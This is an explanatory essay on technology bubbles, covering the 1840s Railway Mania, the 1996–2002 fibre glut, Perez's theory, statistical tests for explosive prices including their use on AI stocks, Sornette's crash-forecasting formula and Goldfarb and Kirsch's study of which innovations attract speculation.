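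In *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that bubbles can end technological stagnation because they get people to work on related problems at the same time. Suppose a chip maker and a software company must each spend $60 million. Each will earn $100 million if the other also invests, and $20 million if it doesn't. Each should invest only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to invest. Shared excitement can convince each company that the other will invest, so both do, which makes their beliefs correct. Hobart and Huber's examples include the Manhattan Project, Apollo, fracking and bitcoin.

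This mechanism is plausible, and it resembles van Lente and Rip's account of Moore's law as a promise that came true because chip makers believed it. The evidence for it is weaker, because most of these cases are famous successes. Hydrogen cars also had enthusiasts, government targets and large budgets, but they lost to battery cars. Apollo and the genome project are also poor evidence for speculation in particular, since governments paid for most of both.

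### The British Railway Mania of the 1840s

British investors had good reasons to like railways by 1843. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The leading lines paid good dividends, and interest rates were low.

A new railway needed its own Act of Parliament, mainly because its promoters needed the power to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised about 800 miles of line in 1844, more than 2,700 in 1845 and about 4,500 in 1846, when it passed more than 260 railway Acts. Parliament judged the schemes largely one by one, so companies could win approval for lines that would compete for the same traffic.

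Railway promoters sold partly paid shares. A buyer might put down £5 on a £50 share and owe the other £45, which the company would demand in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line. If the value of a fully paid share rose to £55, the £5 stake was worth £10, so a 10 percent rise doubled the buyer's money. If the value fell to £45 or less, the stake was worth nothing, and the owner still had to pay the calls. The economic historian Gareth Campbell found that these shares magnified gains and let promoters launch many schemes at once, and that the calls later pushed prices down.

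Railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845, according to Campbell and John Turner's price index. They began to fall that autumn and by 1850 had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Construction peaked much later than share prices. Odlyzko reports that in 1847 the railways employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. Perez puts railway investment that year at 7 percent of national income and nearly 55 percent of all fixed investment. Odlyzko estimates that the whole mania cost as much, relative to the size of the economy, as $4 trillion to $5 trillion would in the United States today. Almost all of the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

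Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised, but the railway network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. The new lines earned less than investors had hoped, and dividends fell by more than half. Some unprofitable companies had been paying dividends with new shareholders' money. George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter, lost his position in 1849 after shareholders investigated his accounts.

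Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that they ignored trustworthy figures showing that there would be too little demand for all the planned lines. Campbell finds that share prices were broadly in line with dividends, growth and risk throughout the mania, and that investors forecast the next few dividends well but failed to foresee the later decline. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a price can match a company's current dividends even if its buyers have overlooked how many rival lines Parliament has just approved. Campbell and Turner find that experienced investors and businessmen supplied much of the capital, so the mania fits poorly with Goldfarb and Kirsch's test for an influx of novices.

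### The fibre glut of 1996–2002

The United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, and new companies raced to lay optical fibre between cities and under oceans. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would increase it about 300,000-fold in five years. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was doubling about once a year, or 32-fold in five years.

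Engineers also learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, so each strand could carry far more than its owners had planned. At most 5 percent of long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002. Prices collapsed and the builders could not repay their debts. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. WorldCom's failure in July 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time.

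The new owners had paid so little that they could profit at low prices. Cheap capacity was useful when online video and cloud computing grew rapidly later in the decade, and Google bought unused fibre for its own network. In 2011 another fibre company, Level 3, bought Global Crossing, whose cables stayed in service.

But the glut took a long time to clear. If carriers use 5 percent of their capacity, traffic has to grow 20-fold to fill it. That takes just over four years if traffic doubles every year, and more than seven if it grows by half a year. Better equipment also kept adding capacity, which is why some fibre from the 1990s was still unused in 2009. The long-distance cables did little for households with slow local connections, which telephone and cable television companies had to upgrade separately.

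### What would have been built without the speculation?

Belgium's government planned and built a national railway network of about 350 miles by the mid-1840s without a British-style mania. France, where the state planned the main lines and private companies ran them, had fewer than 2,000 miles in 1850, about a third of Britain's total. France was also less industrialised and had just been through a revolution, so speculation explains only part of the difference. The comparison suggests that Britain would have built its main lines without the mania, but probably later.

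Britain might also have had a better railway network. The economist Mark Casson designed a hypothetical one that would have given much the same service with about 13,000 miles of line, compared with the 20,000 that existed by 1914. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that planners in the 1840s could have built it. Few people then understood what traffic railways would carry, so he thinks a central plan would probably have produced an even less efficient network. This is a good reply to comparisons of the mania with perfect planning, but it doesn't show that the mania was better than slower private building.

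Britain had another railway boom in the 1860s instead of building slowly. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that it added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s, with the help of opaque accounts and new financial devices. So the losses of the 1840s didn't frighten investors away for good, and a single overshoot didn't complete the network, contrary to what Perez's scheme might suggest.

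Roads, which Perez lists among the main networks of the age of mass production, are harder to reconcile with the claim that building requires speculation, because governments paid for most of them. The American interstate highways, begun in 1956, relied largely on fuel taxes. The internet also began with public money, as Perez and Janeway both acknowledge. Speculation and taxation can therefore both pay for a network that private owners can't make profitable. A boom is faster, and it doesn't need a government that knows what to build.

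### Whether the assets last until people need them

A network built too early can still be useful if it lasts until demand arrives. If that takes eight years after construction, a cable that works for 30 years has 22 left, but a computer chip worth running for only six has none. Railway land and earthworks last even longer than cable, although their owners have to renew the track.

The main weakness in comparing AI data centres with railways is that much of the spending goes on chips, which large cloud companies write off over about five or six years. The buildings and power connections last much longer, though, and old chips can be moved to less demanding work. In a 2025 article, Janeway warns that many data centres could become stranded assets, like unused railway track and fibre-optic cable. He thinks an early end to the boom might help by stopping some of them from being built, and that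 a truly productive bubble will most likely come years later.

Knowledge can outlast equipment. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* gives the example of a feature that Microsoft added to its web browser in 1999, while it was competing with Netscape. The feature let a page fetch new data without reloading, which later made it practical to do office work in a browser. Microsoft was already very profitable and could have paid for the feature without a bubble, but the boom contributed a rival that made it hurry.

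### Who paid

Shareholders in the Railway Mania still owed calls, the further payments due on their shares, so they could not write off their losses and move on. Those payments took money out of the rest of the economy while Britain was also paying for grain imports after bad harvests. In the financial crisis of October 1847, the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes.

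The damage after 2000 was milder, as Janeway argues, but the fibre companies fit his account worse than any other part of the boom. They had borrowed heavily, so their lenders lost money along with their shareholders. A bust can also slow the technology itself. The failure of London's electric-light companies in the 1880s delayed adoption, and investors' losses in clean energy after 2008 made venture capitalists wary of the field.

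Benefits to later users don't compensate the people who paid, because the two groups are usually different. A useful network also doesn't justify everything that speculators funded alongside it. Perez's fifth revolution includes the housing and credit boom of the 2000s, but by her account that boom no longer centred on the new technologies and had lost its experimental role.

### Where the years since 2000 belong

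Perez's book came out soon after the dot-com crash and treated it as the turning point. By her theory, prosperity should have followed once governments reformed finance. In 2009 she explained why it had not. The losses after 2000 fell mostly on the Nasdaq, low interest rates shortened the recession, and growth in China and the former Soviet bloc supported demand. Politicians therefore felt little pressure to regulate, and a second bubble followed in housing and finance. She now treats the two bubbles as one event in two stages.

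Perez thinks the turning point is still not over. She dates the recessions after earlier bubbles to 1793–97, 1848–50 and 1890–95, and then to 1929–33 in Europe and 1929–43 in the United States. strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age* puts the length of the turning point at two to 17 years. Even a 17-year turning point would have ended in 2017 if it began with the dot-com crash, or in 2025 if it began in 2008.

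Stratechery argues that the deployment period has already happened. Billions of people came online after 2000, and large established companies such as Apple and Google gave investors some of the best returns. That would put information technology in maturity, with cryptocurrency as a possible successor. Perez had answered this kind of argument in 2019: "I see the present as the 1930s". Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) also places the revolution near its end and expects the next one in the late 2020s, perhaps in biology or materials. It adds that earlier deployment periods were not golden ages for workers, who faced falling wages and unrest in the early 19th century and saw political reform only at the end.

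In 2022, Perez gave six reasons for the delay, three to do with the nature of the revolution and three to do with its context (*Articles and Blogs*). According to Just Two Things, the first three are that the technology replaces mental labour, that it spread across the world, and that its infrastructure arrived late. The other three are the power of global finance, an ageing political class, and China. Each is plausible, but a theory based on five cases becomes hard to test when one of them needs six special explanations. A review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* had already called for simpler mechanisms and more observations.

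Perez's dates for earlier revolutions also vary. She puts the railway crash in 1847, two years after shares peaked. Her table places the Belle Époque after the crash of 1890–93, but in the interview *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025) she dates it from 1871, four years before the revolution it belongs to began. She has always said that her model should guide historical research and that nobody should force events to fit it. That is a reasonable defence of the model as history, but it makes the model less useful for forecasting.

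A sixth revolution could restart the whole sequence, but Perez (2024) says in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI isn't one, because it depends on microprocessors and the internet. She compares it to plastics in the 1930s, which changed almost every industry but belonged to the age of oil and mass production. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that governments had met the crashes of 2000 and 2008 "with free money to continue the casino", and that this installation period and turning point were the longest on record. She said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

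These readings lead to different forecasts:

| Position of the present | Held by | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| A long turning point | Perez | Prosperity if governments act, probably after another crash |
| Maturity, with crypto as a possible successor | Stratechery | A long installation period for crypto, including a bubble |
| Near the end of the revolution | Just Two Things | A new revolution in the late 2020s |

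Perez forecasts that investors will overbuild, prices will then collapse, and wide prosperity can come only afterwards, if governments change the rules. She denies that technology determines the outcome. Her scheme gives no dates and can't be used to identify the decisive crash when it happens. Perez counts the falls in technology shares in 1983 and 1987 as early tremors, and says that quick recoveries from such episodes made investors more confident. Someone who sold in 1987, thinking the frenzy had ended, would have missed the entire internet boom, and someone who expected the prosperous years to begin after 2000 would have faced the 2008 crash.

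## The view that prices show a bubble before it bursts

Some econometricians and physicists think share prices can supply the dates that Perez's scheme lacks. If investors extrapolate from past gains and their buying pushes prices up further, prices should accelerate in a way that ordinary growth doesn't. Econometricians have built tests for such bubbles, and Sornette, a physicist and co-author of the social bubble hypothesis, uses a formula that also estimates when a bubble will end.

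### Testing for explosive prices

The tests start from a simple regression:

this month's change in p = a + b × last month's p + random noise

Here p is the logarithm of the price, so equal changes in p are equal percentage changes in the price. The full version adds a few earlier price changes to allow for short-run momentum. If b is zero, the change doesn't depend on how high the price is, and economists call the series a random walk. If b is negative, a high price tends to fall back. If b is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets, and the series is called explosive.

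Suppose b is 0.03 in monthly data. The equation then has one balance point, and any gap above it grows by 3 percent a month, which doubles it in about 23 months:

| Months | Gap in p | Price above the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 36 | 0.29 | 34% |
| 48 | 0.41 | 51% |
| 60 | 0.59 | 80% |

Steady growth doesn't count as explosive. If a share price rises 2 percent every month, its logarithm rises by the same amount each month, so b is zero however high the price goes.

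Explosive growth is hard to detect at first. In the table, it adds only 0.3 percent to the price in the first month, while the Nasdaq's annual volatility of 41 percent in March 2000 implies typical monthly moves of about 12 percent. Researchers therefore need many months of prices and a threshold to distinguish acceleration from chance. They simulate thousands of random walks, estimate b for each, and set the threshold at a value that only 5 or 10 percent of the estimates exceed.

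Early attempts to detect bubbles from prices failed. In 1988 Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman tested American share prices from 1871 to 1986 and found no explosive growth. George Evans argued in 1991 that their test was very unlikely to find any, because when a bubble swells and bursts several times, the collapses offset the accelerations and the whole record looks like a random walk. Phillips, Wu and Yu addressed this problem in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (2011) by repeating the test on a growing sample, starting with only the early years and adding a month each time. They date the start of the bubble to when the test result first rises above the threshold, and its end to when the result falls back below.

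When the sample keeps growing, an early crash stays in every later regression and can hide the next bubble. *Testing for multiple bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015) therefore tries many starting points for each month and keeps the strongest result. In a long record of the S&P 500, this moving-window method identified the well-known booms and crashes, while the growing-sample method found far fewer.

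Explosive prices can be rational. A rational bubble has to grow in proportion to its own size, which is the pattern the tests look for. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2007), the working paper that preceded the 2011 article, also shows that changes in the return investors require can make fundamental value explosive. It lists herd behaviour and sensible responses to news among the possible causes of explosive prices. So the tests can show that prices are accelerating but not that they are too high.

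### When the Nasdaq bubble began

The 2007 working paper dates the Nasdaq's explosive period from June 1995 to August 2001. Phillips and his colleagues took the start date, 18 months before Greenspan's remark about irrational exuberance, as support for the remark. Later researchers got quite different dates. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) adjusted the thresholds to account for changing volatility. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used moving windows, both on the raw index and after removing an estimate of technology's contribution to fundamental value.

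| Method | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Growing sample | June 1995 | August 2001 |
| Growing sample, adjusted for volatility | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Moving windows | November 1999, after a brief signal in May 1996 | March 2000 |
| Moving windows, adjusted for technology | December 1999 | March 2000 |

An investor who sold in mid-1995 would have been right about the bubble but almost five years early. The Nasdaq's low after the crash was above its August 1995 level, so the seller could never have bought back at a lower price. Interest on the cash would have made up the difference only if the seller had bought back fairly near the bottom, seven years later.

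November 1999 would have been a much better time to sell. The Nasdaq passed 3,000 that month, so a seller would have missed a further rise of about two-thirds but avoided a loss of more than 60 percent from the selling price. The end dates could also have been useful, because the Nasdaq was still near 3,700 at the end of September 2000 and went on to lose another 70 percent.

Nobody had these dates in the 1990s, because the tests didn't exist yet. Each regression uses only prices up to its own month, so a computer could in principle have produced the signals at the time. But researchers chose the sample, the window and the threshold long afterwards, and different choices shift the estimated start by more than four years. Confirming a signal also takes time. In their recent daily data, Sarkar and Wells accept a start only after the result has stayed above the threshold for two months, and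 an end only after it has stayed below for one month.

### Why the tests give false alarms

The usual thresholds come from random walks with constant volatility, while real markets have calm and volatile periods. The regression gives a high b when the largest rises come while the price is already high. This can happen by chance in a volatile period, because the price moves far from its average and takes large steps while it is there. A few such steps upward in a row can dominate the estimate. Simulated walks with constant volatility rarely behave like this, so the threshold is too low for a volatile share.

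Sarkar and Wells use Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, as an example of the problem. The growing-sample test detects a bubble in its shares from June to November 2023, a period of high volatility. With thresholds from simulations in which volatility changes and persists, the test no longer detects that bubble. Sarkar and Wells also added bubbles to simulated prices to measure how often each test found them. In one design with constant volatility, their version detected the start of the bubble 81 percent of the time and the older one 73 percent. In a similar design with changing volatility, the rates were 80 and 74 percent. Their version did better in both designs, but its advantage was no larger when volatility changed, so the adjustment for volatility can't fully explain the improvement.

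New technology can also set off a false alarm, which is a more serious problem for studying technology booms. If investors foresee that a technology will make dividends grow quickly for some years and then level off, they pay for the extra dividends in advance. As the best years get closer, investors discount them less, and the price can accelerate without any bubble. Chen and colleagues simulated bubble-free markets of this kind. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent signalled a bubble in 93 percent of the samples when applied to share prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

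Their remedy is to estimate how prices moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents before the boom, subtract that part, and test the remainder for explosive growth. High share prices can raise investment and patenting, so the subtraction may remove part of a real bubble. Explosive growth that remains is therefore good evidence of a bubble, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one. For example, high share prices help companies pay for data centres, which the method then counts as a reason for the high prices.

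### What the tests find in AI shares

Sarkar and Wells tested 12 large technology and chip companies. The older growing-sample test found explosive prices in 11 of them for 2022–2026, and in 10 of the 11 it could cover for 2018–2020. With the adjusted thresholds, only Tesla qualified in the earlier period, and six companies did in the later one: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chip manufacturer TSMC. They consider the older results implausible, although in a sector-wide boom most shares could be overpriced at once. The clearest episodes are these:

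| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |

The Nvidia dates are uncertain, because the same paper also gives November 2023 to September 2024. More importantly, Nvidia didn't crash when the episode ended. Its shares reached about $147 in November 2024, higher than at any time during the supposed bubble. Tesla did crash, but only after reaching a new peak in November 2021, eight months after the end date. By January 2023 it had lost nearly three-quarters of its value. In both cases, the end date marks a pause in the acceleration, and someone who sold then would have missed further gains.

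The evidence for the individual companies is also weaker than a list of six bubbles suggests. About one random walk in ten passes the threshold, so testing 12 companies should produce about one false alarm even if none is in a bubble. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a range of plausible values for each company's growth coefficient. Only for Micron does every value in the range imply explosive growth, while the other companies' ranges are compatible with a random walk.

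Studies of the market as a whole contradict one another. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applies the moving-window test and reports bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the seven largest technology companies except Apple. Sarkar and Wells find no significant explosive growth in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026. Chen and colleagues find none between 2020 and 2025 after subtracting the effect of technology, though signals remain for Tesla and, surprisingly, Apple. They also report that the relationship between prices and their technology measures changed over time, which makes the subtraction less reliable.

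The three teams disagree more because of their methods than their data, since they all study much the same shares. Someone who thinks technology explains most of the rise will choose a test that allows for its effect and probably find no bubble. The tests were supposed to avoid arguments about fundamental value, but researchers now have those arguments when choosing which test to use.

### Sornette's formula for the end date

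Sornette, working with Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and others, wanted to forecast when a bubble would end as well as detect it. The formula, called the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS), describes the price at time t:

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tc | The critical time, when growth of this kind has to stop |
| A | The logarithm of the price at tc |
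| B | How far below A the price was earlier (negative in a bubble) |
| m | How sharply growth accelerates (between 0 and 1) |
| C | The size of the swings around the rising curve |
| ω | How quickly the swings get shorter |
| φ | The point in a swing that the price has reached |

Without the swings, the formula gives a curve that gets steeper until it is vertical. Suppose the price will be 200 at tc, m is 0.5 and B is −0.2, with time in months:

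| Months before tc | Price | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 75 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 6 | 123 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 141 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 164 | 10.0% |

At tc the growth rate would be infinite, which is impossible, so the growth pattern has to change by then. The swings also help estimate tc. If ω is about 9, each swing lasts half as long as the one before. An analyst who has seen swings of 12 and then six months can add up the remaining ones (three months, one and a half, and so on) and conclude that the bubble has about six months left.

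The theory behind the curve combines imitation with the logic of a rational bubble. As traders imitate one another more closely, the chance grows that many will sell at once, so the price has to rise faster to keep investors in. If a crash would halve the price, growth of 2 percent a month compensates for a 4 percent monthly chance of a crash, and growth of 10 percent for a 20 percent chance. The growth rate therefore rises with the risk of a crash, unlike in the earlier example of a rational bubble, where the yearly risk stayed at 20 percent and gave no hint of timing.

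Even if the theory is right, tc is only the most likely time for what Sornette's group calls a "change of regime", which can be a crash or just slower growth. In the example, with three months left, the bubble has a 50 percent chance of crashing before tc. If it reaches tc, the rise may level off without a crash. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010), also from the group, extends the idea to "negative bubbles", in which a price falls ever faster until it rebounds.

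### The Financial Bubble Experiment

It is easy to fit a flexible formula to a crash that has already happened, so in November 2009 Sornette's group began a test using forecasts made in advance. At first they published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered a word. They released the documents six months later. Because the fingerprints were already public, the group could not rewrite a forecast or leave out a failure without readers being able to tell.

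Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) made four forecasts in the first round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. For each asset, they fitted the formula to many stretches of the price record and gave a central window with a 60 percent chance of containing the bubble's end and a wider window with a 90 percent chance.

| Asset | Central window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Ibovespa share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | The rise flattened in the window, and an 11 percent fall came about two weeks after the wider window closed |
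| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed one or two months before the forecast, and prices never fell by more than 0.7 percent |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13 percent fall began in the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12 percent fall began in the window, but most of the loss was soon recovered |

The group counted Brazil and gold as successes, the bonds as a bubble that had ended too early, and cotton as unclear. That is fair given the group's aims, but none of the four assets crashed in the sense of losing half its value, and gold went on to a much higher peak in 2011. The wider window for gold ran for almost 11 months, and a volatile asset will often fall by a tenth in that time without any bubble. Sornette and colleagues admit they would have liked to define success precisely in advance. They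 also left open how often such forecasts would succeed by chance, which we would need to know to judge how impressive two successes out of four are.

In the second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven bubbles and gave end dates for four, including one in the Nasdaq. The central window for the Nasdaq was 5 July to 12 August 2010. The index had already peaked on 23 April, before the group made the forecast, and had fallen 17 percent to its low for the year on 2 July, three days before the window opened. By December it was above its April peak.

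The third round was the largest. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) listed 27 bubbles in November 2010 and forecast end dates for 25 of them. They later scored each forecast from −1 to 1 on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 of the 25 the top score. The forecasts for Taiwan's main share index, Starbucks and the equipment-hire company United Rentals got the worst score.

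The 15 hits out of 25 weren't independent, because markets around the world dipped together that month. About 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last prices the group used. A forecaster who had expected one general dip in mid-November would have scored nearly as well. Many of the dips were also brief. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, counted as a hit but ended the year higher than it had been before the dip.

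Cotton appeared in all three rounds of forecasts. After the first, the group correctly concluded that the bubble was still growing. In November 2010 it gave 12 and 13 November as the central window for the bubble's end, and the price fell sharply that month. But cotton then climbed past $2 a pound, peaked in March 2011 and lost more than half its value by the end of that year. The group had correctly identified an unstable market well over a year before the crash, but the end dates it forecast coincided with two temporary price falls and missed the final peak.

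Woodard and colleagues compare detecting a bubble to diagnosing cancer, and forecasting its end to estimating how long the patient will live. Their experiment gives some evidence that bubbles can be detected, but much less that their end can be forecast. The group reasonably answers the complaint that its bubbles were small by pointing out that booms like the one that ended in 2000 come once or twice a decade, so a test limited to them would take longer than an academic career. But success with small corrections may not carry over to large ones, the ones most people want to foresee.

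### Does the formula really fix a date?

The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and very different sets of them can fit the same prices. In the example above, moving tc three months later, changing m to 0.3 and adjusting A and B to fit produces a second curve that is almost the same as the first. From 24 months to three months before the original tc, the two never differ by more than 0.6 percent, which is less than many shares move in a day. But at the end of that period, the first curve has the bubble ending in three months at a price of 200, while the second has it ending in six months at about 430.

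In 2013, David Bree, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano found that tc is among the parameters that are hardest to estimate from prices. They concluded that the published ranges for the end date were probably too narrow. The swings should help in estimating tc, since their timing depends on it, but an analyst can find meaningless swings in noisy prices.

In the same year, Bree and Nathan Joseph tested the formula on 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven of the best fits had values in the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. Bree and Joseph also objected that some fitted curves fall during their swings. The theory treats price growth as compensation for the risk of a crash, which can't be negative, so the expected price can't fall during a bubble. However, they thought the formula could have predicted the Hang Seng's large fall in the global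 financial crisis.

Sornette's side has answered most of these points with better procedures. In 2013, Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette rewrote the formula so that a computer searches for only three of the seven numbers and calculates the other four directly, which makes the fits more stable. Analysts can reject any curve that implies a negative crash risk. They can also fit hundreds of stretches of prices and report how many agree. That share was informative even in the first round of the experiment, when 69 of 212 stretches gave an acceptable fit for Brazil but only 11 of 619 did for the bonds, whose forecast came too late.

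These changes help more with unstable fitting than with the deeper problem that different end dates can produce nearly the same prices. They also give the analyst more choices about which fits to keep, which makes sealed forecasts even more important. Dated LPPLS forecasts for AI shares are hard to find. Wang and Chen's proposed method for judging the AI boom uses the formula as only one of several kinds of evidence, and they warn that it needs careful calibration. Sealing a set of end dates for the leading AI companies, defining success beforehand, and comparing the results with randomly chosen dates would test the method far better than fitting it to the dot-com crash again.

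## Which technologies attract bubbles and which do not

Most of the evidence for the five explanations comes from famous bubbles, such as those in railways and internet shares. This evidence can't establish what causes bubbles, because it leaves out the technologies that had none. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this mistake to studying the diets of racehorses by looking only at winners. If every winner of the Triple Crown, a set of three American races, ate more grain than vegetables, that would not prove grain makes horses fast, because the horses that finished last may have eaten the same food. Likewise, every famous technology bubble had an exciting story behind it, but so perhaps did many technologies whose shares never soared.

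Studying only famous cases also makes bubbles seem more common than they are. The finance historian William Goetzmann searched 42 national stock markets since 1900 for sharp rises followed by equally sharp falls and found few, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*.

### Fifty-eight innovations

Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to include technologies without bubbles, so they started from economists' lists of the inventions behind long waves of growth and chose 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. For each one, they read histories and old newspapers to find out how people expected to make money from it and who could invest. Where no share index existed, they sometimes built one from original records.

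Goldfarb and Kirsch also had to decide what counts as a boom and bust. Shares in young companies move a lot even in ordinary times, so they judge price swings against a share's usual volatility. A 40 percent rise in a year is four times the normal movement for a utility whose share price usually moves by about 10 percent, but it is normal for a new radio company whose shares usually move by 40 percent. They call their measure of speculation "frothiness". Kirsch told Federal News Network that they look for a rise and a fall within a moving seven-year window.

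Goldfarb and Kirsch found that radio, aircraft and transistors had bubbles, while lasers, polyester, freon and FM radio did not. A technology's importance was not enough to create a bubble, since they found no speculation in insulin, which saved the lives of diabetic children.

Television is a borderline case. Kirsch recalled in the interview that television shares rose by about two standard deviations but did not fall, and said "it's not a bubble if it doesn't pop". The summary of the book's first chapter, however, describes television and the telephone as having a milder boom and bust than radio. A small change in the threshold can evidently determine whether such a technology counts as having had a bubble.

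### The four factors

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that make a bubble more likely and combine them into a score from 0 to 8. One factor is uncertainty, especially about who will profit. When radio was new, department stores broadcast programmes to attract shoppers, RCA broadcast to sell radio sets, and dozens of independent stations tried to make a business of broadcasting itself. Nobody knew whether broadcasters, set makers or transmitter makers would earn the profits.

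This kind of uncertainty can raise the price of a whole industry. Suppose radio will earn $100 million in total, and either set makers or broadcasters will get all of it. Half of all investors are 80 percent sure that the set makers will win, and the other half are 80 percent sure of the broadcasters. If each half buys only the shares it favours, it will pay up to $80 million for them. The industry can then be valued at $160 million, although no investor expects it to earn more than $100 million. Limits to arbitrage can stop short sellers from closing the gap.

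If one company controls the technology, investors all bid for the same profits and the gap disappears. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore expect strong patents to make bubbles less likely, even before anyone knows how the owner will make money.

The second factor is whether the public can buy shares in pure plays, companies whose business is mostly one technology. Without them, investors who are excited about a technology can't invest in it directly. Someone who bought Ford shares in 2019 because of electric cars was mostly buying a maker of petrol cars, while Tesla's shares depended on electric ones. This factor matters almost by definition, since a technology without pure plays has no share price of its own to rise and fall. It still explains a good deal, because large, diversified companies developed many important technologies.

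The third factor is a story that leads many investors to the same belief. It is easier to tell such a story about human flight than about a new way of making steel or Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. An event can also turn scattered interest into a common belief. After Charles Lindbergh's 1927 solo flight across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public. The *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, in which a German airship burned while landing in New Jersey, ended interest in airships. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no such event for the laser or polyester, and no plausible story about entrepreneurs getting rich from either.

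The last factor is the presence of novice investors, who are more likely to mistake understanding a product for understanding the business. In 1922 a woman who had heard a radio in a department store wrote to the *New York Tribune* to ask which stock would make money. She was right that radio would be useful, but she assumed that the makers of radio sets would earn the profits, which Goldfarb told Federal News Network was "completely wrong".

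Novices are hard to count in old records, so Goldfarb and Kirsch estimated how many households owned shares, listed inventions and laws that made trading easier, and calculated how many months an average worker had to work to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange. The data for the 1990s are better, and they show that professionals can be novices too. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of venture investments in 1990–94 and 40 percent by 2000. Inexperienced traders also produce the largest bubbles in laboratory markets, which supports the emphasis on novices.

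### One lighting system in two cities

Electric lighting gives a rare chance to compare the same technology in two markets. On 29 April 1879, Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with 12 arc lamps, which make light by passing a current across a gap between two carbon rods. Newspapers were impressed, and people began to think electric light was inevitable, but it was much less clear how to make money from it. Nobody had yet invented an electricity meter, so companies didn't know whether to charge by the lamp, by the amount of power or by subscription.

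Cleveland therefore had the uncertainty and the story, but the public could buy hardly any shares. The city's business elite financed Brush Electric and its offshoots through personal connections, and most held their shares for the long-term return. Until Cleveland got a stock exchange in 1900, local newspapers quoted prices for only two companies in Brush's circle. Perhaps 40 dubious promoters tried to raise money for lighting schemes in the city, apparently with little success.

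In London, by contrast, the Anglo-American Brush company sold regional rights to Brush's system, and the buyers set up companies known as "little Brushes". In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with a planned capital of £9 million. In mid-May, the parent company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

London's exchange was open to small investors and small companies. It charged lower commissions than New York's and would list any security that people wanted to trade. Payment was due the next day in New York but once a fortnight in London, so London traders could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before they had to pay. British journalists started writing about electric light as an investment, while American ones wrote about its magic.

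The comparison is good evidence that access to shares matters, because the lamps were the same in both cities. But the cities differed in other ways. British law gave local lighting companies a monopoly for a fixed period, which made their shares easier to sell to the public. The evidence from Cleveland is also less complete, because privately held shares leave few price records, so Brush's backers may have overpaid too.

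### The telephone before and after it had a market

The early telephone shows how hard it can be to decide whether a technology attracted a bubble. In mid-1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his invention, the National Bell company offered shares with a face value of $100, but they sold for only $50. Investors had good reasons to hesitate, because telephone exchanges, which let any subscriber call any other, were only a year old, and Western Union, the leading telegraph company, was competing with Bell.

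The two companies then agreed to stay out of each other's business, and within months National Bell sold its last 500 new shares for $600 each. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether the buyers were speculating. The twelvefold rise in price could reflect a mania, but it could also reflect the fact that Bell had just lost its most dangerous competitor.

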